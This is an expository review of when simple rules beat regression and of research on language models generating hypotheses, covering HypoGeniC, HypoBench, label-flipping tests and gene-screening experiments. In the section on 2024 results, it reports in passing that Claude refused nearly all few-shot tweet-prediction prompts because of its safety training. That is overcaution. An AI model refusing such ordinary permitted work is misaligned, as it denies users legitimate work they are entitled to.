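Gigerenzer and Brighton report that early work found equal weights did well under three conditions: the cues explain at most half of the variance, there are ten or fewer cases per cue, and the cues correlate with one another. The inequality accounts for all three. Poor predictability means a large s², few cases per cue mean a small n/m, and correlated cues can stand in for one another, which makes D small.

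The crossover also appears in real data, though not always within the sample sizes tested. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, revisited one problem from the contest, predicting which of two houses sold for more, given ten cues. Take the Best predicted better than regression after 20 training comparisons and worse after 100. On another problem, picking the larger of two cities, Gigerenzer and Brighton found that Take the Best predicted better than a linear method close to logistic regression at every sample size they tried.

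### Simple rules as very strong priors

Parpart and colleagues proved that equal weighting and regression are two ends of one scale. They call equal weighting "tallying" because using it to choose between two options comes down to counting the cues in favour of each.

Their starting point is ridge regression, a common form of shrinkage. It chooses the weights w that make

(squared errors on the training cases) + θ · (sum of squared weights)

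as small as possible. With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression, and a larger θ pulls the weights towards zero. The same estimate comes out of a Bayesian calculation that gives each weight a bell-curve prior centred on zero with standard deviation η, where θ = s²/η². A smaller η is a stronger prior.

To get to tallying, they added the assumption that the sign of each weight is known, by cutting each bell curve in half at zero and keeping the correct side. The data can move the centre of a weight's distribution by an amount proportional to η², while the width of the distribution is proportional to η. As η shrinks, the shift becomes negligible next to the width, and every weight ends up with the same half bell curve, whose mean is η·√(2/π), or about 0.8η. The weights are tiny but equal, and only their ratios matter when the task is to pick one of two options.

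Suppose that in 20 comparisons, cue A points to the right option 16 times and cue B 12 times, and the two cues are uncorrelated. Ordinary regression gives A three times the weight of B. With known signs and s² = 1, the ratio falls to 2.2 for η = 1, 1.4 for η = 0.1 and 1.04 for η = 0.01. At η = 0.01, the 20 comparisons have almost no influence, and the method is effectively tallying.

Take the Best needs a different prior, one that suppresses the overlap between cues but not their individual value. Parpart and colleagues copied the outcome once for each cue and ran a separate regression on each copy. In cue A's regression, the weight on A is free, and the prior pulls the weights on all other cues towards zero. When the prior is weak, every regression matches ordinary regression. When it is extremely strong, each regression uses only its own cue, with a weight of 2v − 1, where v is the share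 of comparisons that the cue gets right among those where it differs between the options. If cue A is right 16 times out of 20, its weight is 0.6. The prediction follows the regression with the largest output. Since each cue can only favour one option, favour the other or be tied, under the extremely strong prior that regression belongs to the most valid cue that isn't tied, which is the cue Take the Best uses.

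The derivation of tallying is cleaner than that of Take the Best. For Take the Best, the prior supplies the weights, but the instruction to follow the largest output is a step the researchers added. They also acknowledge that the model is misspecified, because the problem has one outcome, not several copies of it.

### Is it ever best to ignore information?

From these proofs, Parpart and colleagues concluded that discarding information is never optimal. If tallying is one extreme and regression the other, the best method should lie between them, using the data but trusting them less than regression does. They tested this on the same twenty data sets with 10, 20 and 115 training comparisons, using a thousand random splits for each. In all twenty data sets, at every training size, accuracy on new comparisons was highest with a prior of intermediate strength.

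Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the success of simple rules differently. They call it "less is more", meaning that beyond some point, more information or computation makes predictions worse, even when it takes no effort to obtain. On the city problem, Take the Best did better than a neural network, a nearest-neighbour method and two kinds of decision tree at every sample size. A version of the rule that ranks each cue by what it adds to the cues already consulted uses more of the information in the data, but it was only about as accurate as the more complex methods. In two artificial data sets, nearly all of the difference between the two versions came from variance, though the version that used more information did better in one of them.

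Both sides agree that regression overfits small samples, but Gigerenzer and Brighton compare the simple rule with methods that people actually use, while Parpart and colleagues compare it with the best prior on a scale of priors. The formula for the ideal blend supports Parpart and colleagues in principle, since a blend with t = d beats both the guess and the estimate, but using it requires knowing d.

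Their simulations don't resolve the same difficulty. They scored 21 strengths of prior on the test comparisons, so the peaks show that a better strength existed, but a researcher with ten comparisons would have to find it without those scores. The signs of the cues in the tallying model also came from the full data sets, including the test cases.

When the methods were given the signs, regression beat tallying at every training size, even with only ten comparisons. When they had to learn the signs from 10 or 20 comparisons, tallying beat regression in 11 of the 20 data sets and Take the Best beat it in 18. Regression therefore seems to struggle with small samples largely because it gets signs wrong. Someone with prior knowledge can help a good deal by supplying the signs and using the data to estimate the sizes of the weights.

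I. J. Good's 1967 theorem supports the view that information can't hurt. He proved that a person who updates on free information should never expect to make worse decisions as a result, but he calculated that expectation from the person's own prior. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern examine a prior chosen merely for convenience. A forecaster must predict an outcome that is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the loss from a wrong 1 is 1.4 times the loss from a wrong 0. Without an informative cue, always predicting 0 is best. The forecaster has a cue that is in fact worthless, has seen four earlier cases, and starts from a uniform prior over all possible relationships between cue and outcome. Chance patterns in the four cases sometimes lead the forecaster to predict 1, and the expected loss is more than 10% higher than for someone who ignores the cue.

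The opposite mistake, ignoring a cue that matters, can be worse. If the cue determines the outcome completely, the same forecaster is right after four cases, and the person who ignores it is wrong half the time. Grünwald and Halpern also suggest a repair: a prior that puts a 50% probability on the cue being worthless, a possibility the uniform prior gave no weight. So the example supports both camps, because the information could have been used better, but only by someone who thought of the right prior.

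*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) takes the argument for ignoring cues further, with a proof about an agent that is unsure how reliable its cues are. This agent does best by consulting the cues in order of validity and stopping after a certain number, a procedure that under some conditions has the same structure as Take the Best. If all cues are equally valid and there is little doubt about their reliability, the agent uses every cue and the procedure becomes tallying. The theorem gives conditions under which stopping early is optimal, but how many real problems meet them remains an empirical question.

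A person can get much of the benefit of the ideal blend without knowing its strength by shrinking the fitted weights towards a sensible target. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, shrank regression weights towards a tallying or Take the Best solution instead of towards zero. They used 50 training comparisons from each of the twenty data sets and varied the strength of the pull. Ordinary ridge regression lost accuracy when the pull was too strong, because it pulled every weight to zero. The versions with a simple rule as their target stayed accurate over the whole range, because a very strong pull only turned them into that rule. Shrinking towards a scrambled set of regression weights didn't give this protection. For anyone who has a plausible simple rule and a few dozen cases, shrinking towards the rule is a better default than using the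 rule alone or the data alone.

### The price of searching

So far, the form of the rule was fixed and only its weights had to be estimated. Trying several rules and keeping the best adds another source of error, which grows with the number of rules tried.

If we test twenty rules that are no better than a coin toss on 50 examples, half of each kind, each rule will get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. If the results are independent, the best rule will typically get 31 or 32 right, about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. It will look about 63% accurate but will be right only half the time on new cases. The best of a thousand such rules would look about 73% accurate.

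A standard bound shows how much doubt such a search leaves. For one rule chosen before anyone looks at the examples, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of the observed accuracy differing from the true accuracy by more than e is at most

2·exp(−2n·e²)

For k rules, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than e can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is k times as large. This step is called the union bound. Setting the total to 5% and solving for e gives

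e = √( ln(2k/0.05) / 2n )

All k observed accuracies are then within e of their true values with at least 95% probability, so the same bound holds for whichever rule turns out best.

| Rules fixed in advance | 50 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±19 points | ±6 points |
| 20 | ±26 points | ±8 points |
| 1,000 | ±33 points | ±10 points |

If the best of twenty rules scores 70% on 50 examples, it could therefore be useless. The same score on 500 examples would rule that out at this level of confidence. The number of examples matters much more than the number of rules, because the bound depends on k only through its logarithm. The bound also overstates the margin. For twenty independent coin-toss rules and 50 examples, the true 95% margin is about 21 points.

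The bound holds only if the rules existed before the examples did. A language model that reads 50 labelled reviews and then writes twenty rules has effectively chosen from all the rules it might have written for different reviews. A vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10³⁰ ten-word strings, and with k that large, the margin for 50 examples is 85 points, which is too wide to be useful. The rule may still be good, but its score on the reviews that produced it isn't evidence of that. Testing the one chosen rule on 50 held-out reviews brings the margin back to 19 points.

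Most of those strings are nonsense that no language model would propose, and the calculation can use prior knowledge to account for this. Before seeing the examples, someone must assign each possible rule a numerical probability q, with the probabilities adding up to at most one. The 5% risk is then divided among the rules in proportion to q, and 1/q replaces k in the formula. With 50 examples, a rule with a prior probability of one in four has a margin of 23 points and a rule with one in a million has a margin of 42, so a surprising rule needs more evidence than an obvious one.

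### When the new cases come from somewhere else

Everything above assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Under distribution shift, a regression may estimate the wrong thing very precisely. Suppose the coefficient in the new setting differs by b from the one in the setting that supplied the data. The estimate's expected squared error in the new setting is then b² + s²/n. A fixed guess that is off by d in the new setting wins while

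n(d² − b²) < s²

With s² = 1 and d = 0.3, the crossover was at 11 cases. It moves to 20 if b is 0.2. If b is 0.3 or more, the guess is more accurate at every sample size. Prior knowledge therefore remains useful at larger sample sizes after a shift, if it describes the new setting at least as well as the old one. More data from the old setting reduces s²/n but not b.

A second question is whether the fitted rule should be simple or flexible. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) answer it for a case where the straight-line part of the relationship is the same in both settings and only the curves, thresholds and interactions change. Suppose a flexible model learns from one hospital's records that two conditions together raise a patient's risk by ten points more than their separate effects would suggest. If the extra risk at a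 second hospital is four points, the flexible model is off by six, and a linear model that omits the interaction is off by four. If the extra risk is six points, the flexible model is closer.

The break-even point is one half. In general, write g for the nonlinear part in the old setting and h for the nonlinear part in the new one, and let A be the average of g·h divided by the average of g². The linear model has the lower squared error in the new setting when A is below ½. This assumes that both models learned the old setting perfectly. With limited data, the flexible model usually has more estimation error, and the threshold becomes

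½ + (V_F − V_L) / (2 · average of g²)

where V_F and V_L are the estimation errors of the flexible and the linear model. If the average of g² is 0.04, V_F is 0.03 and V_L is 0.01, the threshold is 0.75, so a nonlinear pattern has to keep three quarters of its strength to be worth carrying over. Small samples and distribution shift thus both favour the simpler model. The formula depends on the estimation errors being unrelated to the nonlinear patterns, which Lin and colleagues call a strong assumption.

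Nonlinear patterns might also be less stable because important causes often go unrecorded, and a model then uses the recorded variables as stand-ins for them. In hospital records, for example, a particular combination of tests may indicate that a doctor was worried, but not at a hospital that orders those tests routinely. Imperfect records also blur complicated patterns more than simple ones. For normally distributed variables, if the record correlates 0.5 with the true state, the linear part of a relationship keeps half its size, the quadratic part a quarter and the cubic part an eighth. A small sample is unlikely to show clearly what is left.

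Linear models can also be unreliable. A relationship that changes between settings can be linear, like the weight on the word "Chicago" in the hotel reviews, and a linear model will learn it as readily as a flexible one. If a nonlinear relationship is stable, leaving it out only reduces accuracy. If the true relationship is curved, the best straight line through it depends on which part of the curve the cases come from, so the line can change even when the relationship doesn't.

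Equal weights give some protection against changes in how strongly each cue predicts the outcome. Suppose two uncorrelated cues correlate .40 and .20 with the outcome in the old setting, and .20 and .40 in the new one. Weights fitted perfectly to the old setting give a correlation of .45 there and .36 in the new one, while equal weights give .42 in both. But if the second cue's correlation changes from .20 to −.20 while the first stays at .40, equal weights drop to .14 and the fitted weights to .27. The results in favour of equal weights therefore carry over to new settings as long as the cues' correlations with the outcome keep their signs. A formula's advantage over an inconsistent judge carries over more generally, because its consistency doesn't depend on where the cases come from.

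Accuracy estimates transfer least well to new settings. The margins in the table above, like any score on a random held-out sample, apply only to new cases from the same source. A prior strength that does best on such a sample will probably be too weak elsewhere, because the sample reflects s²/n but not b². Lin and colleagues recommend holding out entire hospitals, regions or periods, as the 2011 study of fake reviews did with hotels, and fixing both models before the outcomes in the new setting are known. Even then, the relevant sample size is the number of settings. A thousand reviews from three new cities can be enough to estimate accuracy in those cities to within a few points, but they provide only three tests of whether a rule works in a new city.

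## Hypotheses that beat direct prompting

A small sample can mislead any method that learns from it, but a language model can also use its prior knowledge. It can propose many plausible rules and use the examples to decide which to keep. The best-known method of this kind is HypoGeniC ("hypothesis generation in context"). Zhou and colleagues, who published it in 2024, found large gains over direct judgment with the models of the time.

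### How HypoGeniC searches

The search starts with ten labelled examples. The model reads them and writes a first set of hypotheses, for instance that tweets with a link get fewer retweets. HypoGeniC keeps a pool of 3 or 20 hypotheses and goes through the other training examples one at a time. For each example, it takes the hypotheses with the highest rewards (two from the small pool, ten from the large one) and has the model predict the label with each of them separately. It then updates their rewards. The reward of hypothesis i is

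rᵢ = cᵢ/nᵢ + α · √(log t / nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of examples the hypothesis has been tested on, cᵢ is how many of those it got right, t is the number of training examples visited so far, and α is 0.5. The first term is accuracy. The second is a bonus for hypotheses that have been tested on few examples, and it comes from research on how a gambler should divide plays among slot machines with unknown payouts.

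Suppose that after 100 examples one hypothesis has been right on 52 of 80 and another on 6 of 10. Their rewards, accuracy plus a bonus, are 0.65 + 0.12 = 0.77 and 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94, so the second gets priority for further trials. If it is still right only 60% of the time after 80 trials, its bonus will have shrunk to about 0.13 and it will fall behind.

When enough of the tested hypotheses get an example wrong, that example goes into a store of failures. Once the store holds ten, the model writes new hypotheses from them, and the old and new hypotheses with the highest rewards stay in the pool. The new hypotheses are first scored on the same ten failures and the ten initial examples, so their early rewards come partly from the examples used to write them.

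The simplest way to use the surviving hypotheses on a new case is to apply the one with the highest training accuracy. Another method has the model pick the relevant hypotheses, predict with each and take a vote weighted by training accuracy. Two other methods show the model some training examples that each hypothesis predicted correctly, and the model uses the hypothesis whose examples most resemble the new case.

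### The gains of 2024

Zhou and colleagues tested HypoGeniC on one synthetic task and three real ones. In the synthetic task, the model predicts the colour of the shoes a customer will buy, which always matches the customer's shirt. The real tasks are to spot fake hotel reviews, pick which of two headlines for an article got more clicks, and pick which of two tweets got more retweets. Each task had up to 200 training examples and 300 test cases. The few-shot prompts contained three examples. The table averages the results for Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5-turbo and the open model Mixtral.

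| Task | Few-shot | HypoGeniC, best setting | Gain in points | HypoGeniC, single best rule from 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe colour | 67.7% | 99.3% | 31.7 | 99.3% |
| Fake reviews | 54.1% | 68.0% | 13.9 | 62.0% |
| Headlines | 58.4% | 61.8% | 3.3 | 58.0% |
| Tweets | 37.0% | 61.9% | 24.9 | 59.2% |

The gain on tweets is misleading because Claude's safety training made it refuse nearly all the few-shot prompts, so it scored 0.3%. The other two models gained an average of 6.5 points, though GPT-3.5-turbo did one point worse with hypotheses than without. On headlines, none of the three models had a statistically significant gain at the 95% level.

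The third column also favours HypoGeniC, because it shows the best result over five training sizes, two pool sizes and four ways of predicting. If forty settings each had a true accuracy of 60% and independent scores, the best score on 300 cases would be about 66%. The real settings overlap, so the inflation is probably smaller. The last column fixes the training size and the way of predicting, but still shows the better of the two pool sizes. In that column, the gain on fake reviews falls to 7.9 points and the gain on headlines disappears. Part of that drop may be a real loss of accuracy from using only one rule, since most hypotheses about reviews described either genuine or fake ones but not both.

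Zhou and colleagues also scored the models' hypotheses in hindsight, counting a case as correct if any hypothesis in the pool got it right. Accuracy on the real tasks was 84% to 89%. But three coin tosses would include a right answer 87.5% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the hypotheses are good.

Whether HypoGeniC beats supervised learning depends on the task and the number of labeled examples. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller language models, RoBERTa and Llama-2-7B, adjusting their weights to fit the labels. With 200 examples, both scored 49% to 51% on headlines and tweets, no better than guessing, and HypoGeniC beat Llama-2-7B by 12.1 and 11.6 points. With 1,000 examples, RoBERTa reached 60% and 62% on these tasks, close to HypoGeniC's best results. On fake reviews, where single words are strong cues, the fine-tuned models reached 84.0% and 88.7% with 200 examples,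 while HypoGeniC's best result was 75.3%.

Hypotheses transferred better than fine-tuned models to reviews from other cities and websites. The fine-tuned models lost 10 or 11 points of accuracy, while HypoGeniC gained 1.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the language model. With Claude it reached 74.7%, just above RoBERTa's 73.0% but below Llama-2-7B's 78.7%. Its average advantage over few-shot prompting was 19.1 points, partly because Claude's few-shot score was 41.7%, which is worse than guessing. Comparing different ways of using the rules gives clearer evidence that the rules themselves carried over. Accuracy with the single best rule rose by at least 3.4 points for every model. When the prompt combined rules with training examples, accuracy fell for every model, probably because those examples all came from Chicago.

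### HypoBench

In April 2025, *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison, testing six ways of generating hypotheses on seven real tasks. Three tasks used reviews, headlines and tweets. The other four were to recognise AI-written stories, persuasive arguments, highly cited papers and signs of stress in Reddit posts. Each task has a second test set from a different source or domain. The table gives average accuracy on these shifted sets.

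| Way of predicting | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot judgment | 61.8% | 60.1% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| Few-shot judgment | 65.7% | 68.9% | 72.5% | 66.9% |
| Prior-only hypotheses | 62.4% | 63.4% | 62.8% | 62.9% |
| Hypotheses from examples, no search | 66.1% | 74.5% | 68.2% | 61.6% |
| HypoGeniC | 71.2% | 77.8% | 72.3% | 70.0% |
| HypoGeniC with literature | 75.3% | 78.0% | 76.2% | 74.9% |

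HypoGeniC beat zero-shot judgment by about ten points on average and few-shot judgment by a little over four, though it did not improve on few-shot judgment for Llama. Hypotheses based only on the model's prior knowledge did no better than zero-shot judgment on average, so writing a rule down isn't useful in itself. Liu, Huang and colleagues write that every data-driven method beat few-shot prompting, but the table shows that Llama and DeepSeek did not when they wrote hypotheses from the data without a search.

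They also fine-tuned a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters on each task's training data. It reached 84.7% on new cases from the same source, compared with 76.0% for the best hypotheses. On the shifted sets, the two scored about the same, at 77.3% and 78.0%.

Nobody knows the true rules behind the real tasks, so the benchmark also has five synthetic tasks, most with rules that the researchers chose. A discovery score measures how much of the true rule a method recovers. When a single feature decided the outcome, such as an A in maths for college admission, HypoGeniC with DeepSeek scored 93.8%. When the rule combined conditions three or four levels deep, DeepSeek was still the best model but scored only 38.8%. Randomly changing some labels or adding irrelevant features also reduced its score to about 40%.

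Most of the failures concerned how the features affect the outcome. Averaged over all difficulty levels, HypoGeniC scored 93% to 98% for naming the right features but only 43% to 48% for correctly stating their relationship to the outcome. This resembles Dawes's view that experts are good at choosing variables and bad at combining them. The comparison is loose, though, because a hypothesis counted as naming the right features if it shared even one with the true rule, and some of the tasks list the features in the input. *OpenHypBench*, a newer benchmark from *Searching for What Matters* (2026), includes planted relationships that reverse under some conditions, which makes this kind of error easier to detect.

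Prior knowledge helped the search when correct and hindered it when wrong. One version of the admissions task reversed the rules, so that students with an F in maths got in. All models except GPT-4o-mini still found the simple reversed rules, but the average discovery score on the complex ones was below 15%.

### Adding what researchers already know

The last row of the table uses a method from *Literature Meets Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises up to ten papers on the task and writes hypotheses from the summaries. One version, called refinement, revises each new batch of HypoGeniC's hypotheses alternately against the papers and the failed examples. The other, called union, fills half of the pool with hypotheses from the papers and half with the best ones from the data.

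On HypoBench, adding literature to HypoGeniC raised accuracy by an average of 4.29 points for three of the models but by only 0.14 for Qwen. In the original experiments, with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on five shifted test sets, the combination beat few-shot prompting by 8.97 points and HypoGeniC alone by 3.37. Those gains use the best of three combinations for each test set. With a simple union on every set, the gain over HypoGeniC is about 1.9 points.

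Literature can also make good hypotheses worse. On two test sets of AI-written stories, refinement lowered accuracy by an average of 13.6 points compared with HypoGeniC alone. Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest this happened because papers on the subject contain little about features a reader could recognise. Union avoided this problem because it left the hypotheses from the data unchanged. Keeping the two sources separate until the end is therefore safer when the quality of the literature is unknown.

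### A stronger baseline and newer models

The 2024 comparison gave direct prompting two disadvantages. HypoGeniC could learn from up to 200 labelled examples, while the few-shot prompt contained three. On the real tasks, the prompts for applying a hypothesis also included an instruction to think step by step, while the few-shot prompts called for an immediate answer. Some of HypoGeniC's gain may therefore come from the extra reasoning.

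In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) removed the second disadvantage by letting the few-shot baseline reason step by step, still with three examples. They reran HypoGeniC on five test collections from this line of research. Qwen3-32B wrote the hypotheses, and either GPT-4o or Qwen3-32B applied them. The last column shows their own method, ExperiGen. All figures are averages over the five tasks.

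| Model and test cases | Few-shot with reasoning | HypoGeniC | ExperiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, same source | 72.7% | 76.7% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o, shifted | 75.8% | 76.1% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, same source | 66.6% | 66.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, shifted | 71.8% | 69.2% | 74.7% |

HypoGeniC kept a clear advantage in only one of the four rows. The results behind these averages differed widely between tasks. With GPT-4o on shifted data, HypoGeniC was 8.5 points ahead on persuasive arguments and 14.4 points behind on signs of stress. On a harder task, predicting which replies change someone's mind on Reddit, it scored 61%, compared with 69% for few-shot prompting.

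Sengupta and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they may not have got the best results from HypoGeniC. Still, their rerun makes it doubtful that the 2024 gains apply to models that reason before they answer. It also shows that hypotheses found by a better search can still beat such a baseline. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Qwen3-32B in 2025, so the size of the advantage with current models is still unknown.

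### Content or search

HypoGeniC also uses far more computation than a few-shot prompt. With a pool of 20 hypotheses and 200 training examples, it makes about 1,900 trial predictions before testing. None of these experiments ran a similar search for few-shot prompting, such as trying many sets of three examples and keeping the set that best predicts the other training cases.

HypoBench suggests that the search matters a lot. Hypotheses that models wrote from examples without a search averaged 67.6% on the shifted sets, slightly below few-shot judgment at 68.5%, while HypoGeniC, which does search, averaged 72.8%. The content of the hypotheses may matter too, since choosing among them by training accuracy can only improve predictions on new cases if some are better than others. A hypothesis may be better because it states a fact about fake reviews, or because its wording happens to suit the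 model that applies it.

Giving one model's hypotheses to another shows that some of the gain comes from information the second model can use, and some depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini got 75.3% on the shifted sets with its own hypotheses from data and literature, but 65% to 66% with those of the other three models, about the same as with three examples and no hypothesis. DeepSeek did almost as well with Qwen's hypotheses (74.4%) as with its own (74.9%), and far better than with few-shot prompting (66.9%).

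People can use the hypotheses too. Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave some online participants three hypotheses and others none. Participants with hypotheses identified fake reviews with 65% accuracy, versus 57% for those without, and AI-written stories with 73%, versus 59%. This is good evidence that the content of the hypotheses helps, because the participants' gain can't come from extra model computation. But the control group had no rules, so part of the gain could come from having any checklist to follow. The study also can't show whether the useful content came from the labelled examples or the model's prior knowledge. Testing that would require generating hypotheses without the examples.

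Even a hypothesis that predicts well on held-out data can be wrong about the reason. In a collection of speeches from the US Congress, another automated method found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" indicated a Republican speaker. The phrase is typical of whichever party has the majority, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the association reversed. ExperiGen tests each hypothesis statistically while controlling for other variables, and it rejected this one after controlling for the session. It also uses each test result to revise the hypothesis. When data scientists reviewed the accepted hypotheses, they rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's and 20% to 25% of those from earlier methods.

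## The same hypotheses with the examples removed or relabelled

People who receive a model's hypotheses get better at spotting fake reviews, but the model might have written the same hypotheses without seeing any reviews. Liu, Yu and He compared hypotheses written with and without labelled examples on five tasks. One task used the hotel reviews. The others were to recognise funny Reddit posts, comments that make an online conversation unhealthy, chest X-rays that show pneumonia, and questions about a picture that lead GPT-4o to report an object that isn't there. Each test set was balanced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

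GPT-4o wrote the hypotheses in three ways. In the first, it wrote five hypotheses from a single prompt containing 30 examples. The second, refinement, scored those hypotheses on a separate labelled set, then showed GPT-4o the best five and prompted it to improve on them, for three rounds in total. The third, HypoGeniC, used 50 examples and generated new hypotheses from the cases that the old ones got wrong. The table gives the accuracy of the best of five hypotheses, averaged over three runs.

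| Task | Single prompt, without / with examples | Refinement, without / with | HypoGeniC, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects that aren't there | 63.7% / 63.8% | 66.9% / 63.7% | 61.7% / 65.6% |
| Unhealthy comments | 70.3% / 70.0% | 71.4% / 71.8% | 71.2% / 71.1% |
| Funny Reddit posts | 64.1% / 65.8% | 67.0% / 69.8% | 64.4% / 62.2% |
| Truthful hotel reviews | 69.1% / 68.5% | 69.0% / 69.5% | 69.2% / 62.4% |
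| Pneumonia | 75.9% / 74.7% | 77.6% / 76.2% | 76.8% / 74.6% |
| Mean | 68.62% / 68.56% | 70.38% / 70.20% | 68.66% / 67.18% |

Accuracy was higher with examples in six of the fifteen comparisons and lower in nine. On funny posts, examples raised accuracy by 2.8 points with refinement and 1.7 with the single prompt, but lowered it by 2.2 with HypoGeniC. With 308 test posts, one accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the gains may be due to chance. Going from 10 examples to 100 brought no improvement on funny posts or X-rays. Two other models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, ran only with the single prompt, and their best hypotheses were also slightly less accurate with examples than without.

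Two controls make it unlikely that this tie arose because GPT-4o ignored the hypotheses and judged every case from its own knowledge. When it was given a deliberately bad rule, that truthful reviews contain only positive words, its accuracy fell to 41.6%, which is worse than guessing. When the prompt no longer named the task and only asked whether a text or picture fitted a pattern, the best hypotheses still scored about the same without examples (66.9%) as with them (66.0%).

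### Labels that choose but don't inspire

Only the single prompt without examples used no labels. Refinement and HypoGeniC "without examples" still ranked hypotheses by their scores on labelled cases. The average hypothesis from the single prompt was right 62.1% of the time. With refinement, the average was 66.8% without examples in the prompt and 66.7% with them. In these experiments, labels seem to have helped in choosing among hypotheses but made almost no difference to writing them.

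Someone with a hundred labelled cases could therefore have a model write hypotheses from the task description alone and use all the cases to score them. The scores would then have the narrower margin of error that applies to rules fixed in advance. Refining the hypotheses would lose a little of this advantage, because later hypotheses depend on earlier scores.

### Flipped labels

Liu, Yu and He also swapped the labels, so that the prompt presented fake reviews as truthful and truthful ones as fake. A model that learned only from the examples would then write rules that mistake each kind for the other. With correct labels, the average rule from the single prompt was right 62.7% of the time, so a complete reversal would have lowered accuracy to 37.3%. Swapping the labels lowered it to 60.0%, about 11% of the way to a complete reversal. When each example carried its own label, instead of appearing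 in a list under a heading, the swap moved accuracy only 3% of the way.

Resisting the labels is sometimes reasonable. A person who saw a list of insults labelled as healthy comments would suspect the labels. In a smaller test, GPT-4o received six supposed examples of positive sentiment, wrote a hypothesis and listed the examples that supported it. It consistently left out the negative ones, even when five of the six were negative. Most users would want this if the labels were wrong by accident, but it is a drawback when the labels are right and common belief is wrong, as with the word "I" in the hotel reviews.

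Equally accurate hypotheses can still make different predictions. Two rules that are each right on 68 of 100 cases can disagree on as many as 64. On the hotel reviews, when GPT-4o applied all five hypotheses together, flipping the labels changed nearly half of its predictions. Yet single hypotheses from flipped labels were only about 4.5 points less accurate than those written without examples. On the other four tasks, flipping the labels changed few predictions.

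The wording also differed more on some tasks than on others. In a randomly chosen pair for hotel reviews, both hypotheses were that truthful reviews mention good and bad aspects of a stay. For jokes, the hypothesis written without examples was about surprising twists and the one written with them was about wordplay, both common ideas about humour. Nine people who compared such pairs chose the hypothesis written without examples somewhat more often, in 38% to 43% of cases depending on the task, against 34% to 37% for the one written with examples. Including examples didn't raise the novelty scores that a language model gave the hypotheses.

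### When the model can't already know the rule

All five tasks are familiar, so the model prior is probably strong on them. For the hotel reviews, contamination may also have helped the hypotheses written without examples. Despite the tie, the hotel review labels contained more useful information, since the classifier fitted to 640 reviews was about twenty points more accurate than the best hypothesis. GPT-4o did not find that information in 30 or 50 examples, but a newer model might find more of it.

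Examples matter much more when the rule is arbitrary or new. HypoGeniC's largest gain in 2024, for instance, was on the synthetic shoe task, where nobody could guess the rule from a description. *Hypothesis-Driven Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Agarwal and Yamada, 2026) introduced a new task where giving the model the correct hypothesis raised accuracy from 35.3% to 92.0%. The paper's method, which extracts possible factors from past episodes and then repeatedly writes and checks hypotheses, came close to the higher figure. A hypothesis fitted to data can therefore contain much that the model didn't know, if the search finds the right one.

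That search is difficult without background knowledge. *On Evaluating LLMs' Capabilities as Functional Approximators* (Siddiqui, Chen and colleagues) found that language models are relatively weak at seeing patterns in raw data and much better at using prior knowledge of a domain.

### Shuffled results in the laboratory

A model that runs a series of experiments has more chances to learn from data, since each round of results can guide the next. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether language models use such results. The task was to find "hits", genes that strongly affect some property of a cell when switched off. In one data set, the property is the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. Each of the five data sets contains measurements for more than 18,000 genes, of which 654 to 943 are hits. In each of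 five rounds, the model picked 128 genes and then received the results.

In a second version, Gupta and colleagues shuffled the results among the genes before the model saw them, so the list of outcomes looked normal but gave no information about which genes had worked. The table gives the number of hits after five rounds, averaged over the five data sets.

| Model choosing the genes | True results | Shuffled results |
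|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |

All three models found slightly more hits with the false experimental results than with the true ones, so the true results didn't help any of them. Picking 640 genes at random would find about 31 hits. Claude's knowledge of biology added about 22 to that, Llama's added a few, and Qwen's added none.

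The true results did contain usable information. Gupta and colleagues gave the same task to two classical methods that use embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model internally represents each gene. Linear UCB fits a weighted sum of these numbers to the results so far, adds a bonus for uncertainty like the one in HypoGeniC, and picks genes with high totals. The other method, a Gaussian process, can also fit curved relationships. With Qwen's embeddings, Linear UCB found 93 hits on the interleukin-2 data and 74 on another set, compared with 33 and 26 for Qwen itself. Linear UCB and Qwen had the same representation of the genes, so the difference most likely comes from how they used the results.

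The gene data from Gupta and colleagues don't fully support their claim that classical methods "consistently outperform" the language models. They compared the classical methods directly only with the two small models. Linear UCB won eight of those ten comparisons and the Gaussian process won five. Claude found more hits than either classical method on three of the five data sets, even though it learned nothing from the results. With only five rounds, good prior knowledge can help more than learning from results. The Gaussian process also has exactly the same scores for Llama and Qwen, although their embeddings should differ, so one set may be wrong.

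### Dividing the work

As a remedy, Gupta and colleagues propose a simple hybrid, LLM-guided nearest neighbour. In each round, the language model names five promising genes or molecules. A program then fills the rest of the batch with the untested candidates whose embeddings are closest to those five, on the assumption that similar genes do similar things. The model no longer has to name 128 genes, because the program searches the list of 18,000 for the rest. They report that the hybrid beat the model alone and matched or beat the classical methods.

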